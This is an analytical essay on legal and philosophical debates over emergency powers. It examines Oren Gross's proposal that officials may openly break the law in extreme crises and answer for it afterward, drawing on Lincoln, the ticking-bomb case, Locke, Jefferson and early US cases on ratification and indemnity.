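# Breaking the Law in an Emergency and Answering for It Afterward, Compared with Legal Emergency Powers

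## The problem of government action in an emergency

Emergency powers are those a government may use only during a crisis, such as detaining people without trial, ruling by decree or taking control of private property. Many constitutions and statutes provide for them. But a crisis may arise that the law does not provide for, or in which the only measure likely to work is illegal. Legal scholars and philosophers disagree about what officials should do in such cases. Some hold that officials must keep to the ordinary law whatever happens. Others would write or interpret the law so that the measure becomes legal. Alan Dershowitz, an American law professor, has proposed, for example, that judges issue warrants for torture in cases of extreme danger. Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has argued instead that officials may break the law in a grave enough emergency if they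 do so openly and let the public judge them afterward.

The problem is at least as old as the Roman Republic, which handed power to a single man, the dictator, in times of danger, and it returned to prominence after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) deals mainly with violent crises (war, rebellion, terrorism). It treats economic collapses and natural disasters separately because an economic crisis usually leaves the branches of government enough time to act together, whereas a violent one may call for action before anyone can consult a legislature or a court.

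### Lincoln's question

In the spring of 1861, with several southern states in armed rebellion and Congress not in session, President Abraham Lincoln authorized his commanding general to arrest and hold people the general thought dangerous without the ordinary legal process. Critics objected that a president who had sworn to see the laws faithfully executed should not break them himself. In his *July 4th Message to Congress*, Lincoln replied that the laws were already going unenforced in nearly a third of the states. He asked whether "all the laws but one" should go unexecuted, and the government itself go to pieces, to keep that one from being broken. He added that a president might betray his oath by obeying a single law if the government fell as a result.

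Lincoln's question has an obvious answer only if four conditions hold. The government must be in danger of collapse, breaking the law must help to prevent that, and there must be no lawful way to do so. The breach must also stay small; Lincoln spoke of "some single law" violated "to a very limited extent". An official who obeys the one law under these conditions loses it anyway, along with the rest. But if any condition fails, the country gives up a legal protection and may get little or nothing in return. The person who judges whether the conditions hold is usually the one who wants to act. Lincoln denied that he faced the choice, since he believed that the Constitution permitted what he had done.

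Gross takes the question as the classic statement of the dilemma of a constitutional democracy under attack, but much of his article concerns the opposite danger, that governments do too much. Fear is strongest when courts and legislatures are least willing to restrain the government. He draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on "probability neglect", the tendency to fix on the worst outcome and ignore how likely it is. People also give more weight to a present sense of danger than to a distant, abstract loss of liberty. The historical record partly supports him. William Brennan, then a justice of the US Supreme Court, said in Jerusalem in 1987 that after each security crisis the United States had realized its restrictions on civil liberties were unnecessary, and had then repeated the error in the next crisis. William Rehnquist, the chief justice when Gross wrote, saw more improvement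 from war to war, and he warned that courts can err in favor of liberty as well as against it.

Lincoln's first condition is also met less often than talk of national survival suggests. Gross points out that terrorist groups seldom threaten a state's existence, though he allows that nuclear, biological or chemical weapons could change this. They do their worst damage, he says, by provoking a democracy into authoritarian measures that weaken it from within. Lincoln's argument is therefore most persuasive for the American Civil War, which did threaten the state's existence, and officials who use it for a lesser danger have to show that their case resembles his. In the same message, Lincoln asked more generally whether a government must be "too strong for the liberties of its own people" or too weak to survive.

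### The ticking bomb

Most of the modern debate centers on an imaginary case. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture*, terrorists have hidden a small nuclear device in London and it is about to explode. The police have captured the group's leader. They know he is guilty and knows where the device is, but he refuses to talk. They have no other sources of information left and no time to evacuate the city. There is a reasonable chance that he would talk under torture, which is illegal. May the police torture him?

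The political philosopher Michael Walzer gave an earlier and less tidy version. As Hall (2022) recounts in *Torture and Ticking Bombs*, a newly elected politician must decide whether to authorize the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows where bombs are hidden in buildings around the city. Walzer used the case to discuss "dirty hands", the problem of whether a political leader must sometimes do something morally wrong in order to do right by the public.

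The case has become the standard test because it stipulates nearly all of Lincoln's conditions. The danger is certain and close, the prisoner is guilty, and no lawful method will work. This leaves the questions of whether an official may do something forbidden and how the law should treat the act afterward. But the case assumes a degree of certainty that real officials rarely have, and McMahan, in *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, describes a "large chorus" of philosophers who object to using the example at all.

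Believing that the police should torture the man does not settle what the law should be. Dershowitz argues that because torture is sometimes morally justified, judges should be able to authorize it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on torture accepts his premise but rejects his conclusion, arguing that law is a blunt instrument. Legislators write rules for recurring situations, and many officials apply them over many years, while a moral judgment can take in every detail of one event. The entry's example is a real case in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate the cabin boy to stay alive. The court convicted them of murder, the authorities then commuted their sentence, and nobody proposed an exception to the law of murder for starving crews. Much of the quarrel over emergency action is about whether governments should handle their own worst cases the same way, keeping the prohibition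 and granting mercy (or thanks) afterward.

### The rule of law, habeas corpus, justification and excuse

The rule of law is the ideal that people in authority use their power within a framework of established public rules and not according to their own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) sets out this basic demand and adds that officials must be accountable through law when someone suspects them of acting without authority. Legal philosophers usually add that the rules should be general, clear, public and laid down in advance. Emergencies make these requirements harder to meet because, as Gross notes, they tend to call for decisions about particular cases and for very broad discretion.

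An official can meet the demand to act within the rules without meeting the demand to answer for one's acts, and vice versa. An official who breaks the law openly and then stands trial has acted outside the rules but may satisfy the demand for accountability. Under a statute so broad that nothing an official does could breach it, every act is lawful and there is nothing to answer for. Each arrangement loses part of the ideal, and much of the dispute between Gross and his opponents is over which loss is worse.

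Habeas corpus is a legal procedure that lets a prisoner make the government justify his detention to a judge. Joseph Story, in his *Commentaries on the Constitution* of 1833, described the writ as an order to whoever holds the prisoner to produce him and state when and why he was arrested. If the court finds the explanation inadequate, it orders his release. English kings had sometimes jailed people indefinitely without charge and ignored the writ, and Parliament passed the Habeas Corpus Act of 1679 to stop them.

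Suspending habeas corpus temporarily removes this remedy, which allows the president to imprison people indefinitely without any judicial check, as Barrett and Katyal explain in *The Suspension Clause*. The US Constitution allows suspension only when public safety requires it during a rebellion or an invasion. The clause does not specify which branch may order it. Most lawyers now think that only Congress can, and every executive except Lincoln obtained authorization from Congress first. Barrett and Katyal count four suspensions: the whole country during the Civil War, eleven South Carolina counties overrun by the Ku Klux Klan during Reconstruction, two provinces of the Philippines in 1905, and Hawaii after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Although the Constitution provides for this emergency power, a president who uses it without Congress may be breaking the law.

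Criminal lawyers distinguish between justifying an act and excusing the person who did it. *Justification and Excuse* (Ferzan, 2011) explains that both defenses come into play once it is clear that the defendant committed the offense. *Wrongdoing and Attribution* (Byrd, 1987) defines justification as the defense that the defendant violated a legal norm but the violation was the right action. Killing an attacker in self-defense is the usual example. With an excuse, the act was wrong, but it would be unfair to punish the defendant for it, perhaps because someone held a gun to his head or because he was insane.

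For government action, the difference between justifying and excusing a crime matters mostly because it affects what other officials do later. If a court holds that a policeman was justified in torturing a suspect, other policemen learn that they may do the same in similar circumstances. If the court merely excuses him, they learn that torture is wrong and that he was lucky or deserved pity. The legal defense of necessity, which covers people who break a law to avert a greater evil, usually works as a justification, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on torture warns against letting security agencies rely on it. "Greater evil" is so vague that judges could easily decide in the agencies' favor. In the cabin-boy case, the sailors were neither justified nor excused, but their sentence was reduced.

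### Gross's three responses

Gross sorts the possible responses to an emergency into three.

Business as Usual is the view that ordinary law applies unchanged in an emergency, so the government has only its peacetime powers. Gross's main example is Justice David Davis's opinion in *Ex parte Milligan*, the 1866 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against trying a civilian before a military commission.

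He uses "accommodation" for designs that bend or extend the law to make emergency measures legal. Judges may read existing rules more generously during a crisis, or the legislature may pass special statutes. Chief Justice Salmon Chase took this position in the same case, writing for four justices that Congress could have authorized such commissions in areas of great and imminent public danger.

Under Gross's own proposal, the Extra-Legal Measures model, officials who believe they must break the law to protect the nation in an extreme emergency may do so if they publicly acknowledge what they have done. The people then decide, directly or through their representatives, whether to approve the act or hold the officials to account for it.

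Gross distinguishes his model from what he calls political realism, the belief that law has no bearing on a crisis and that only efficiency and limited resources constrain a government. A realist official breaks the law and owes nobody an explanation, whereas under Gross's model the law stays in force and the official remains subject to it.

### Four questions for any design

Approaches to government action differ in who decides that there is an emergency. Under Business as Usual, nobody has to decide, because the answer has no legal effect. Under the Extra-Legal Measures model, the official decides first and the public reviews the decision later. With a torture warrant, a judge decides, and an emergency statute may leave the decision to the executive, the legislature or both. Gross remarks that forms of accommodation differ mainly in which branch is trusted to balance security against liberty.

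The body with formal authority to decide can also differ from the one that decides in practice. In 1863, during the Civil War, the Supreme Court declined to interfere with the military trial of a civilian in *Ex parte Vallandigham*. Three years later, with the war over, it ruled the other way in *Milligan*, on facts that Gross considers not substantially different. If a court will not contradict the executive until the danger has passed, it has in practice left the decision to the executive.

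Government action in an emergency can be controlled before or after it happens. Prior authorization is permission an official obtains before acting, from a judge, a legislature or a standing law. Ratification is approval the legislature or the electorate gives afterward to conduct that was unlawful or unauthorized when it took place. Control beforehand can prevent a wrong, but it takes time and must rely on what people know during the crisis. Control afterward can draw on much better information, such as whether a suspected bomb existed, but it cannot undo an injury and depends on the act coming to light. In *Are Torture Warrants Warranted?*, Gross (2004) prefers approval by society after the event to approval by a judge before it, partly because he thinks an official who cannot be sure of approval will hesitate.

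An official's act in an emergency may be lawful from the start because a statute or a warrant covers it, or it may be unlawful, and the official may go to prison for it. Several outcomes fall between these and are easily confused. A jury may acquit, a president may pardon, voters may re-elect the person responsible, or the legislature may pass an act of indemnity, a statute that frees officials from liability for unlawful acts already committed. Each of these spares the official, but none of them shows that the act was lawful or that anyone may repeat it. Retroactive approval is also hard to reconcile with the principle that legal rules should exist in advance.

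Officials may claim more than one legal status for the same action. Lincoln told Congress that he had enlarged the army by measures taken "whether strictly legal or not", trusting Congress to ratify them. In the next sentence, he said he believed he had done nothing beyond Congress's constitutional power.

Emergency measures differ in how they end. The torture of one prisoner is over within hours or days, though the precedent remains. A detention program or surveillance system continues until someone stops it, so its design has to include a way of stopping it. A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Repeal and court rulings can also end a power, but only if someone acts. Gross believes that Business as Usual and accommodation both wrongly assume that a clear line divides emergencies from normal times and that exceptional powers will lapse when the danger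 does. When emergency powers instead become part of ordinary law and practice, the process is called normalization. Breaking the law openly leaves no new statute on the books, but it also sets no end date. If the public approves a continuing measure, or fails to object, officials may go on using it.

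## Gross's model: breaking the law openly and answering for it

### The steps of the model

Gross introduces the Extra-Legal Measures model with his own version of the ticking bomb case. The police hold a woman who they are certain has planted a massive bomb in a busy shopping mall. Thousands of people may die, there may be no time to evacuate, and the investigators are sure she will reveal the bomb's location only under torture. Gross predicts that they will torture her whatever the law says. They may ask a judge for a warrant beforehand. Afterward they are likely to deny the torture, say their methods fell short of it, or argue that necessity made those methods lawful. A denial keeps the public ignorant, and a claim of legality suggests that the ban on torture has exceptions. Gross would keep the ban absolute and have the investigators admit that they broke it.

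The model has four steps. Officials face a danger to the nation so grave that they believe they must break the law to avert it. They commit the unlawful act for the public good, not for their own benefit. They then disclose what they did fully and candidly, including that it was illegal. Finally, the people decide, directly or through the legislature, what should happen to them. If the people reject the act, the officials may have to resign, pay damages or stand trial. If the people approve, the legislature may pass an act of indemnity, or voters may re-elect a president by a large majority after a campaign in which the act was a major issue. Officials whom the public neither condemns nor forgives may still face prosecution and lawsuits. Victims may still obtain compensation even if the people approve the act.

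Adopting the model would require almost no change in the law, because Gross relies on acquittals, pardons, indemnities and prosecutors' freedom not to bring charges, all of which already exist. A defender of Business as Usual could accept all of these as ordinary mercy. Gross differs from that view mainly in that he would tell officials beforehand that they may break the law in an extreme case if they are ready to admit it openly. His proposal is therefore closer to a code of conduct for officials and voters than to a new legal power. The code is incomplete, because Gross leaves defining the "appropriate circumstances" for breaking the law to another occasion.

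### Whether the conclusion follows from the premises

Gross asks readers to grant three claims: emergencies call for extraordinary government responses, constitutional arguments have not greatly constrained any government that had to respond to one, and emergency measures will probably seep into the legal system after the crisis ends.

The claim about extraordinary responses is easy to accept because it is ambiguous. A wartime draft or a curfew is extraordinary, but a statute can authorize both. Gross needs the stronger claim that some dangers will require measures that no existing law permits. He argues that legal rules presuppose a more or less normal state of affairs and that the range of possible catastrophes is indefinite, so nobody can write rules in advance that will fit them all. He draws on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist whose theory of the exception he considers normatively unsound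 but partly accurate as description. The argument shows that legislators cannot list every measure they may one day need. But they could still create a fast procedure for approving unforeseen measures, or grant a broad power to do whatever is necessary. Gross has a separate objection to such a grant, which is that officials will abuse it and it will outlast the crisis.

He also points to moral philosophers who defend strict rights but make an exception for catastrophe. Charles Fried holds that some acts are categorically wrong, yet he thinks it would be "fanatical" to insist on this if killing one innocent person would save a whole nation. Robert Nozick and Ronald Dworkin leave room for similar exceptions. These philosophers' views make it more plausible that no legal prohibition should bind absolutely. But Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher on whom Gross often relies, observes that an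 exception for catastrophes does not help with very large harms that fall short of catastrophe.

Gross supports the claim that constitutions restrain little by citing Francis Biddle, the attorney general during the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, who wrote that the Constitution "has not greatly bothered any wartime President". If Biddle is right, that is awkward for Gross's own model, which relies on officials hesitating to do what they know is illegal. Gross could answer that officials do care about legality, and that existing constitutional arrangements fail because a government lawyer can nearly always find an argument that a measure is legal. Officials who gave up such arguments would feel the restraint again. But they would have to give them up voluntarily, and a president who can say that he acted lawfully has little reason to confess to a crime. Gross himself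 notes that since Lincoln's time, defenders of presidential emergency action have invariably claimed that the Constitution already gives the president the power he needs.

The claim that emergency measures seep into ordinary government applies to illegal practices as well as statutes. An illegal practice can also become normal through habit, and it leaves no statute to repeal. The claim therefore supports Gross's model only if illegal measures spread into ordinary government less than legal ones do.

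Even if all three claims are true, they show only that the existing designs will sometimes fail. Gross also has to show that open lawbreaking would fail less often or do less lasting damage, and he argues for this mainly in his replies to objections. His prediction that the investigators will torture the woman anyway does not prove his case either. If every investigator would do it regardless, telling them that they may do so in an extreme case changes nothing. But some investigators might obey an absolute ban, and Gross's message makes them more likely to torture. That may be good in the shopping mall case, where he stipulates that the investigators are right about everything, but it is harmful when investigators are certain and mistaken.

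### The obvious question, the tragic question and dirty hands

Gross denies that a good result makes the act right in every respect, so even if the torture works and the police find the bomb, the public still has something to judge. He borrows a distinction between two questions from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. The "obvious question" is what to do, which he treats as a practical matter of promoting the greatest good for the greatest number. The "tragic question" is whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Torturing the woman might be the answer to the obvious question, but the answer to the tragic question would still be no, because the police will do or allow something terrible whatever they choose. In Gross's view, many people ask only the obvious question. Others ask both but let the first answer decide the second, so they treat an act as morally legitimate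 because they consider it necessary.

The idea has a long history in political thought. In his essay *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber contrasted an "ethic of ultimate ends" with an "ethic of responsibility" and preferred the second for political leaders. As Gross reads him, leaders must be ready to violate even fundamental principles when the good of the community requires it, and they may still have to answer for doing so. Walzer makes the same point in his work on dirty hands, with more attention to character. His moral politician orders the torture of the rebel leader and admits that it was wrong, and we recognize him as moral by his dirty hands. A good person who held no office would refuse to torture the rebel leader, while a bad politician would order it and pretend that his hands were clean.

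This can sound contradictory, because if the politician ought to have given the order, it is hard to see what he did wrong. The usual answer is that one obligation can outweigh another without cancelling it. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend to help at a car accident has done the right thing but still owes the friend an explanation. Gross cites Nozick's view that a person who breaks a rule for good reasons may have a duty to make amends, and Schauer's idea that an obligation can survive being overridden. On this account, the tortured woman keeps a claim against the state even if the torture saved thousands of people.

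Weber and Walzer stop at the moral judgment, while Gross wants to turn it into an institution in which the people answer the tragic question and their answer has legal consequences. However, Nussbaum's question was whether any option was free of serious wrong, and a vote cannot settle that. Voters can decide whether to punish the official, thank him or leave him alone, but their gratitude would not make the woman any less wronged. Gross comes close to admitting this when he allows her to seek compensation after ratification. Elsewhere he writes that necessity may excuse officials, but that only ratification may justify what they did. A legislature can justify an act legally but cannot make it morally right.

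He has another reason for involving the public, which I think is better described as moral education than as judgment.

When officials admit what they did, citizens can no longer claim ignorance and must each take a position on an act the government committed in their name. Gross counts even doing nothing as a choice they are responsible for.

Walzer remarked that if society enforced moral rules as it enforces laws, it would honor the politician for the good he did and punish him for the bad. Gross suggests that it may be better to punish only some of the time, because certain punishment would stop officials from breaking the law even when they should. Officials must therefore fear punishment enough to obey the law in most cases, but have enough hope of escaping it to act in extreme ones. Gross offers no evidence that officials would correctly judge when to break the law.

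### Locke's prerogative

The English philosopher John Locke described something like the model's early steps in his *Second Treatise of Government*. He gave the executive a "prerogative", defined as "the Power of doing publick good without a Rule". A ruler may use it where the law gives no direction, and sometimes directly against the law. Locke thought rulers needed this power because legislators cannot foresee everything that may benefit the community, they may act too slowly in a crisis, and rigid obedience to a law sometimes does serious harm. In his view, a ruler used the power properly if the act tended to the people's good rather than their harm.

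Gross objects that Locke gives the public too small a part. As Gross reads him, Locke holds that the people give general consent in advance to whatever the ruler does for their good, so a well-meant breach is legitimate from the start and needs no one's approval. If the ruler abuses the power, the people have no judge on earth to appeal to, and their only remedy is revolution. Gross wants consent to be explicit, specific to the act, and given afterward.

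This contrast is a little too sharp, because in the passage Gross quotes, Locke defines prerogative as the people's permitting such acts "and their acquiescing in it when so done", which gives them some role after the event. But acquiescence is a weak form of approval, since people also acquiesce when they are frightened or have not heard what happened. Gross's real improvement on Locke is the duty to disclose, because without it no one could tell whether people approved or did not know.

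### Jefferson and the Louisiana Purchase

Thomas Jefferson came closer to the model, and he had to apply his views as president. He had sent envoys to Paris to buy New Orleans and possibly Florida. In 1803 they accepted Napoleon's offer to sell all of Louisiana, although they had no authority to do so. The purchase cost $15 million, more than the annual federal budget, and roughly doubled the size of the country. The Constitution did not explicitly allow the federal government to acquire territory, and Jefferson was committed to reading its powers narrowly.

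On August 12, 1803, Jefferson wrote to John Breckinridge, his floor leader in the Senate, that the executive had "done an act beyond the Constitution". He thought Congress should ratify the Louisiana Purchase treaty and pay for it, then ask the nation to approve, by constitutional amendment, a purchase it had not authorized. He compared the government to a guardian who invests his ward's money in neighboring land. When the ward comes of age, the guardian explains that he acted for the ward's good, claims no right to bind him, and accepts that the ward may disown the purchase. Jefferson was confident that the nation would not disown this one. He added that its act of indemnity would strengthen the Constitution "by more strongly marking out its lines", since forgiving a breach acknowledges the rule. Gross's case for open illegality rests on much the same reasoning.

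Jefferson also anticipated Gross's complaint against accommodation. Senator Wilson Cary Nicholas of Virginia had suggested to him that Congress's power to admit new states might cover Louisiana. Jefferson replied on September 7, in the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Wilson Carey Nicholas*, that this reading would also let Congress admit England or Holland. He would rather ask the nation for more power than assume it by an interpretation that would make federal power boundless and turn the Constitution into "a blank paper".

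But the same letter makes him a weaker example of openness. He wanted Congress to act "with as little debate as possible", especially on the constitutional difficulty, because he had heard that France would use the slightest opening to declare the treaty void. If his friends preferred the broad reading of the Constitution, he would go along with it. Eight days earlier, Jefferson had told his attorney general, Levi Lincoln, that the less anyone said about the constitutional difficulty the better, and that Congress should do what was necessary "in silence". The amendment was never adopted.

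Gross concedes that it is debatable whether Jefferson lived up to his own standards, since he admitted the breach in a private letter. The letters to Nicholas and Lincoln are stronger evidence against him, because they show him trying to keep the admission out of public debate. The public knew about the purchase and opponents raised the constitutional objection, so Congress could judge the bargain, but it had no statement from the president that he had exceeded his powers. Other officials are likely to have the same motive for secrecy, because the urgency that tempts them to break the law can also make it dangerous, or at least inconvenient, to admit that they have broken it. Louisiana was also a very good bargain that might not have lasted, rather than a violent crisis of the kind Gross's article addresses.

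A smaller episode fits Gross's model better. In 1807, while Congress was in recess, the British frigate *Leopard* attacked an American ship, the *Chesapeake*. Expecting war, Jefferson bought military supplies with money that Congress had not appropriated. He promptly reported the purchase to Congress, whose authority he had bypassed, explained that waiting would have lost opportunities that might not return, and asked for approval, which Congress gave. This was a very easy case, because he spent public money on public defense and violated nobody's rights.

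### How Jefferson would have judged officials

Jefferson had more difficulty with General James Wilkinson. Fearing a conspiracy led by Aaron Burr, the former vice president, Wilkinson arrested suspects in New Orleans and sent them to the capital, although the written law entitled them to a trial in the territory. In February 1807 Jefferson wrote to the territory's governor, William C. C. Claiborne, that on great occasions every good officer must be ready to risk going beyond the strict line of the law. He also said he judged his agents there by the danger as it appeared to them.

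Jefferson explained this rule at more length in 1810, in *Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin*. Wilkinson had expected a British fleet from below the city and Burr's men from above. No fleet was coming, and Burr's band had collapsed before it reached the Mississippi. Jefferson insisted that citizens must put themselves in the general's place and not judge him by what they learned later. Gross gives officials less protection. He expects that the public may disagree in hindsight with an official's assessment of the danger, and he treats that risk as a useful deterrent. Jefferson's rule is fairer to an official who made an honest mistake, while Gross's gives officials a stronger reason to check their information before they arrest or torture anyone. Under Gross's rule, though, what happens to some officials depends on luck.

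Jefferson's 1810 letter has become the standard statement of the view that necessity can override written law, and its early examples support that view well. During the Revolutionary War, George Washington fired cannon at a private house where the enemy was sheltering and leveled the suburbs of Yorktown. Jefferson then imagines that in 1805 the president could have bought Florida for a reasonable sum that Congress had not appropriated. Jefferson thought the president should wait if Congress were to meet in three weeks. But if the president foresaw that an opponent like Congressman John Randolph would drag out the proceedings until the sellers changed their minds, he should buy the land and trust the country to forgive him.

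In this example nobody's survival is at stake, and the president acts illegally because he expects the legislature to be slow. Jefferson extends the privilege from the safety of the nation to "some of its very high interests", which an ambitious president could interpret broadly. He excludes minor officials, trifling matters and cases where there is time to follow the law, because he thinks the example of ignoring the law does more harm in these cases than obeying an imperfect one. Otherwise officers must decide for themselves where the line is, at their own risk. Gross's model has the same problem, since the history he relies on shows that presidents can sincerely regard an attractive opportunity as a great occasion.

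### Contempt for the law

Gross collects several objections to his own model. One comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who warned in his 1928 dissent in *Olmstead v. United States* that the government teaches all the people by its example and that a lawbreaking government "breeds contempt for law". Private citizens may then break the law too. Officials who have used illegal power may be slow to give it up, and may claim that the emergency is not over or that another is coming. On this view, a habit of lawlessness may be impossible to undo, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad emergency statute.

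Gross replies that an official who openly admits to breaking a rule acknowledges that the rule still applies. He thinks the alternatives weaken respect for the law more. Under accommodation, people may conclude that the government can make anything legal when it wants to. Under Business as Usual, if officials ignore the rules anyway, people may conclude that the law is a fine ideal but irrelevant in a crisis.

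This reply works for rare acts that officials confess and that the public might really punish. Brandeis was writing about agents who broke the law to convict ordinary criminals, a kind of routine illegality that Gross also condemns. But the reply fails if forgiveness becomes routine. Officials who confess every few years and always go free would teach much the same lesson as officials who never confess, and perhaps a worse one, since the public would have endorsed their lawbreaking.

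### A power without limits

If officials may step outside the law, no legal rule can limit how far they go. Gross adds in a footnote that the model doesn't prevent them from setting aside the duty of disclosure as well.

He relies on other restraints. He argues that officials who have to break the law will feel uneasy and will hesitate, even during the emergency. They also know that they will have to give reasons afterward, which limits what they are willing to do. Practical reasons will not be enough, because officials must also explain why it was right to violate a principle the community values. They cannot be sure of approval, and they should be less confident of it the more important the right they violate.

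This argument has some merit, because a person who must defend a decision in public usually makes it more carefully. But the restraints work on officials who already respect the law and intend to disclose what they do, and the objection is about officials who don't. Gross says that the unease will be strongest where the constitution is old and people cherish it, so the model offers least to new democracies, where the danger of abuse is greatest. One of his examples also works against him. He notes that governments party to human rights treaties must justify emergency restrictions before bodies such as the European Court of Human Rights. Yet those treaties permit and regulate such restrictions, so they are an instance of accommodation, in which a government must give reasons without first having to break the law.

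Later versions of the model clarify its relation to law but do not remove the difficulty. Gross and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin distinguish the model from the realist school of international relations in *Models of extra-legality* (2006), a chapter of their book on emergency powers. Their example of realism is Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, who said of the Cuban missile crisis that law "simply does not deal with such questions of ultimate power". Gross restated his position in *Extra-legality and the ethic of political responsibility* (2008), in a volume edited by Victor Ramraj. In this version, the official must both acknowledge the act and accept its possible consequences. Gross had already written in the 2003 article that officials must assume the risks, but the new wording brings them closer to civil disobedients, who break a law publicly and submit to the penalty.

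In the same chapter, Gross begins to answer critics who say he puts officials in a "legal black hole", an area free of legal control. Accepting the consequences is a fair answer for the official, since the law still applies and a court may convict him, but it is a poor one for a prisoner under torture, whom the law does not protect at the time.

Gross also sets no limit on what the public may approve. He admits that, taken to its extreme, the model would let the people ratify acts that subvert the constitutional order. He considers exempting fundamental rights or vulnerable minorities from ratification, but finds that this would conflict with leaving the decision to the people. He finally relies on the judge Learned Hand, who said that no constitution or court can save liberty once it has died in people's hearts. That may be true, but it applies equally to every other design, so it gives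 no reason to prefer this one. Gross also cites the law professor Henry Monaghan, who expected the political process almost always to sustain a popular president, even one who sacrifices the interests of an isolated minority. People in such a minority would have the most to fear from a popular vote, so the objection succeeds on this point.

### Precedents and the return to normal

Gross is most convincing on precedents. During the Second World War, the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in *Korematsu v. United States*. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, did not expect the army to obey the Constitution in every wartime decision, but he objected to the Court's ruling that the exclusion was constitutional. He argued that an unconstitutional military order will probably end with the emergency, while a judicial opinion approving it remains "like a loaded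 weapon" for any later official with a plausible claim of urgent need. If officials admit that their act is illegal, as Gross proposes, judges don't have to reinterpret a constitutional right to allow it.

The model also benefits courts. Judges who fear that a generous reading of a right will one day cripple the government may read it narrowly in ordinary times. Gross thinks they could stop worrying if they knew that officials could act illegally in a real catastrophe. Justice Joseph Story took a similar position in *The Apollon* in 1824, writing that the court should ask only whether someone had broken the law and leave any indemnity to the legislature. But judges can rely on this only if officials are fairly willing to break the law when it matters, while Gross also needs officials to be very reluctant for the deterrent to work.

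The argument also works better for legal precedents than for political ones. Gross quotes Machiavelli, who warned that using unconstitutional means for a good end makes it easier for someone to use them for a bad one. Locke observed that the reigns of good princes were the most dangerous to liberty, because their successors claimed the same freedom without the same intentions. Gross accepts that an illegal act may set a political precedent for the next emergency, and that ratification can take the form of a new statute or even an informal change to the constitution, in which case the measure becomes law after all. He answers that this could not happen without informed public participation. That is better than a change nobody notices, but the resulting law could still be bad. The comparison with judicial opinions also makes his model look somewhat better than it is, since a statute with a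 sunset clause can authorize a measure without leaving a permanent principle behind.

Gross also faces a charge of inconsistency. He criticizes the other designs for assuming that emergencies are separate from normal times, yet his claim that officials' illegal acts will not corrupt the ordinary legal system seems to depend even more heavily on that separation. He concedes that his model relies on it, but says it does so as little as possible. He argues that because officials face more serious consequences for breaking the law than for using a power it gives them, they will act less often, and there will be fewer emergency measures to spill over into ordinary government.

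With this reply, Gross avoids contradicting himself, since he no longer has to claim that a firm boundary exists. The case for the model also comes to depend on a prediction that officials who have to confess would use drastic measures less often than officials who have legal powers. That seems reasonable for a single act of torture, where the breach is obvious and the official is personally exposed. It is much less certain for a surveillance or detention program that runs for years. Many people share responsibility for such a program, each renewal is a smaller step than the original decision, and officials have a strong incentive to find a legal basis for it before they have to confess.

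## What counts as public ratification, and what it deters

Gross predicts that officials who have to confess will seldom break the law. An official who is confident of forgiveness loses little by confessing, so the prediction depends on who can forgive him, what their forgiveness changes and how often they grant it.

### Approving the act and sparing the official

Strictly speaking, ratification has to come from the legislature or the electorate. Of the devices in his model, Gross counts only legislation and re-election as ratification. He lists prosecutors' discretion, acquittals and pardons separately, as "other mechanisms" that make it easier to live with an act that was both necessary and wrong. Public silence about a secret program is not ratification either, because people cannot approve what they have not heard of.

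According to Gross, whether ratification makes the act lawful depends on the kind of ratification and the particular case. Most of the available forms leave the act unlawful.

| Form | Who decides | Effect on the official | Does the act become lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute approving the act retroactively | Legislature | Has the authority he lacked at the time | Yes, if the legislature could have authorized it beforehand |
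| Act of indemnity | Legislature | Escapes civil or criminal liability | Usually not, though it depends on the wording |
| Reimbursement | Legislature | Recovers the damages or fine he paid | No |
| Re-election | Voters | Stays in office | No |
| Decision not to prosecute | Prosecutor | Avoids a trial | No |
| Jury nullification (acquittal despite the evidence) | Jury | Goes free on that charge | No |
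| Pardon | President or other executive | Escapes punishment | No |

A legislature cannot retroactively approve what the constitution forbids it to authorize. Congress could ratify Lincoln's enlargement of the army, as it did in August 1861, but it could not ratify torture. Gross notes that an official whose own country forgives him for torture may still be prosecuted or sued abroad, because international law bans torture absolutely.

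The forms also affect the victim differently. Someone injured by an official keeps his damages if the legislature reimburses the official, and he can usually still sue after a pardon, but an act of indemnity may take away his claim.

### Captain Little and General Jackson

In 1799 the United States and France were fighting an undeclared naval war, and Congress had banned trade with French territory. The statute let the president order the navy to seize American ships sailing to a French port. The secretary of the navy told his captains to stop ships sailing from French ports as well, and to look out for American ships carrying Danish papers. On December 2 Captain George Little of the frigate *Boston* captured the *Flying Fish* on her way from Jérémie, in what is now Haiti, to the island of St. Thomas. She was in fact Danish. The trial judge ordered her returned but refused to award damages,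 because Little had good reason to suspect she was American. A higher court reversed the decision on damages, because the statute did not allow Little to seize a ship leaving a French port, even an American one.

The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Little v. Barreme* in 1804. Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he had at first wanted to excuse an officer who obeyed orders and let the owner pursue the government instead, but his colleagues changed his mind. He wrote that the president's instructions could not "legalize an act which, without those instructions, would have been a plain trespass", and Little had to pay. In January 1807 Congress passed an act for Little's relief (*Private Acts of the Ninth Congress of the United States*). It directed the Treasury to cover the damages, interest and charges but did not declare the seizure lawful.

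Gross reads the case as an early version of his model. In his account, the Court recognized that Little had done the right thing but held it illegal, and Congress then covered his damages. Little had risked both losing in court and being refused help by Congress. But Marshall said only that the executive's reading of the statute was better calculated to make the trade ban effective, not that the seizure was right. Little was also following orders that misread a statute, rather than choosing to break the law for his country's sake, so the fear of going without ratification could hardly have influenced him. The people who wrote the orders paid nothing. The case is better evidence that courts and legislatures can divide the work sensibly. The judges ruled on legality and awarded the owner his damages, and Congress decided who should bear the cost.

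Congress helped many officers in the same way. In *Public Wrongs and Private Bills*, Pfander and Hunt (2010) found that federal officers who lost lawsuits over their official acts could petition Congress for money to pay the judgment, and that Congress granted it fairly routinely. This was good for victims, who normally could not sue the government but could sue an officer whose judgment Congress would usually cover. It also gave officers who knew of the practice less reason to fear a judgment than the strict rule in Little's case suggests.

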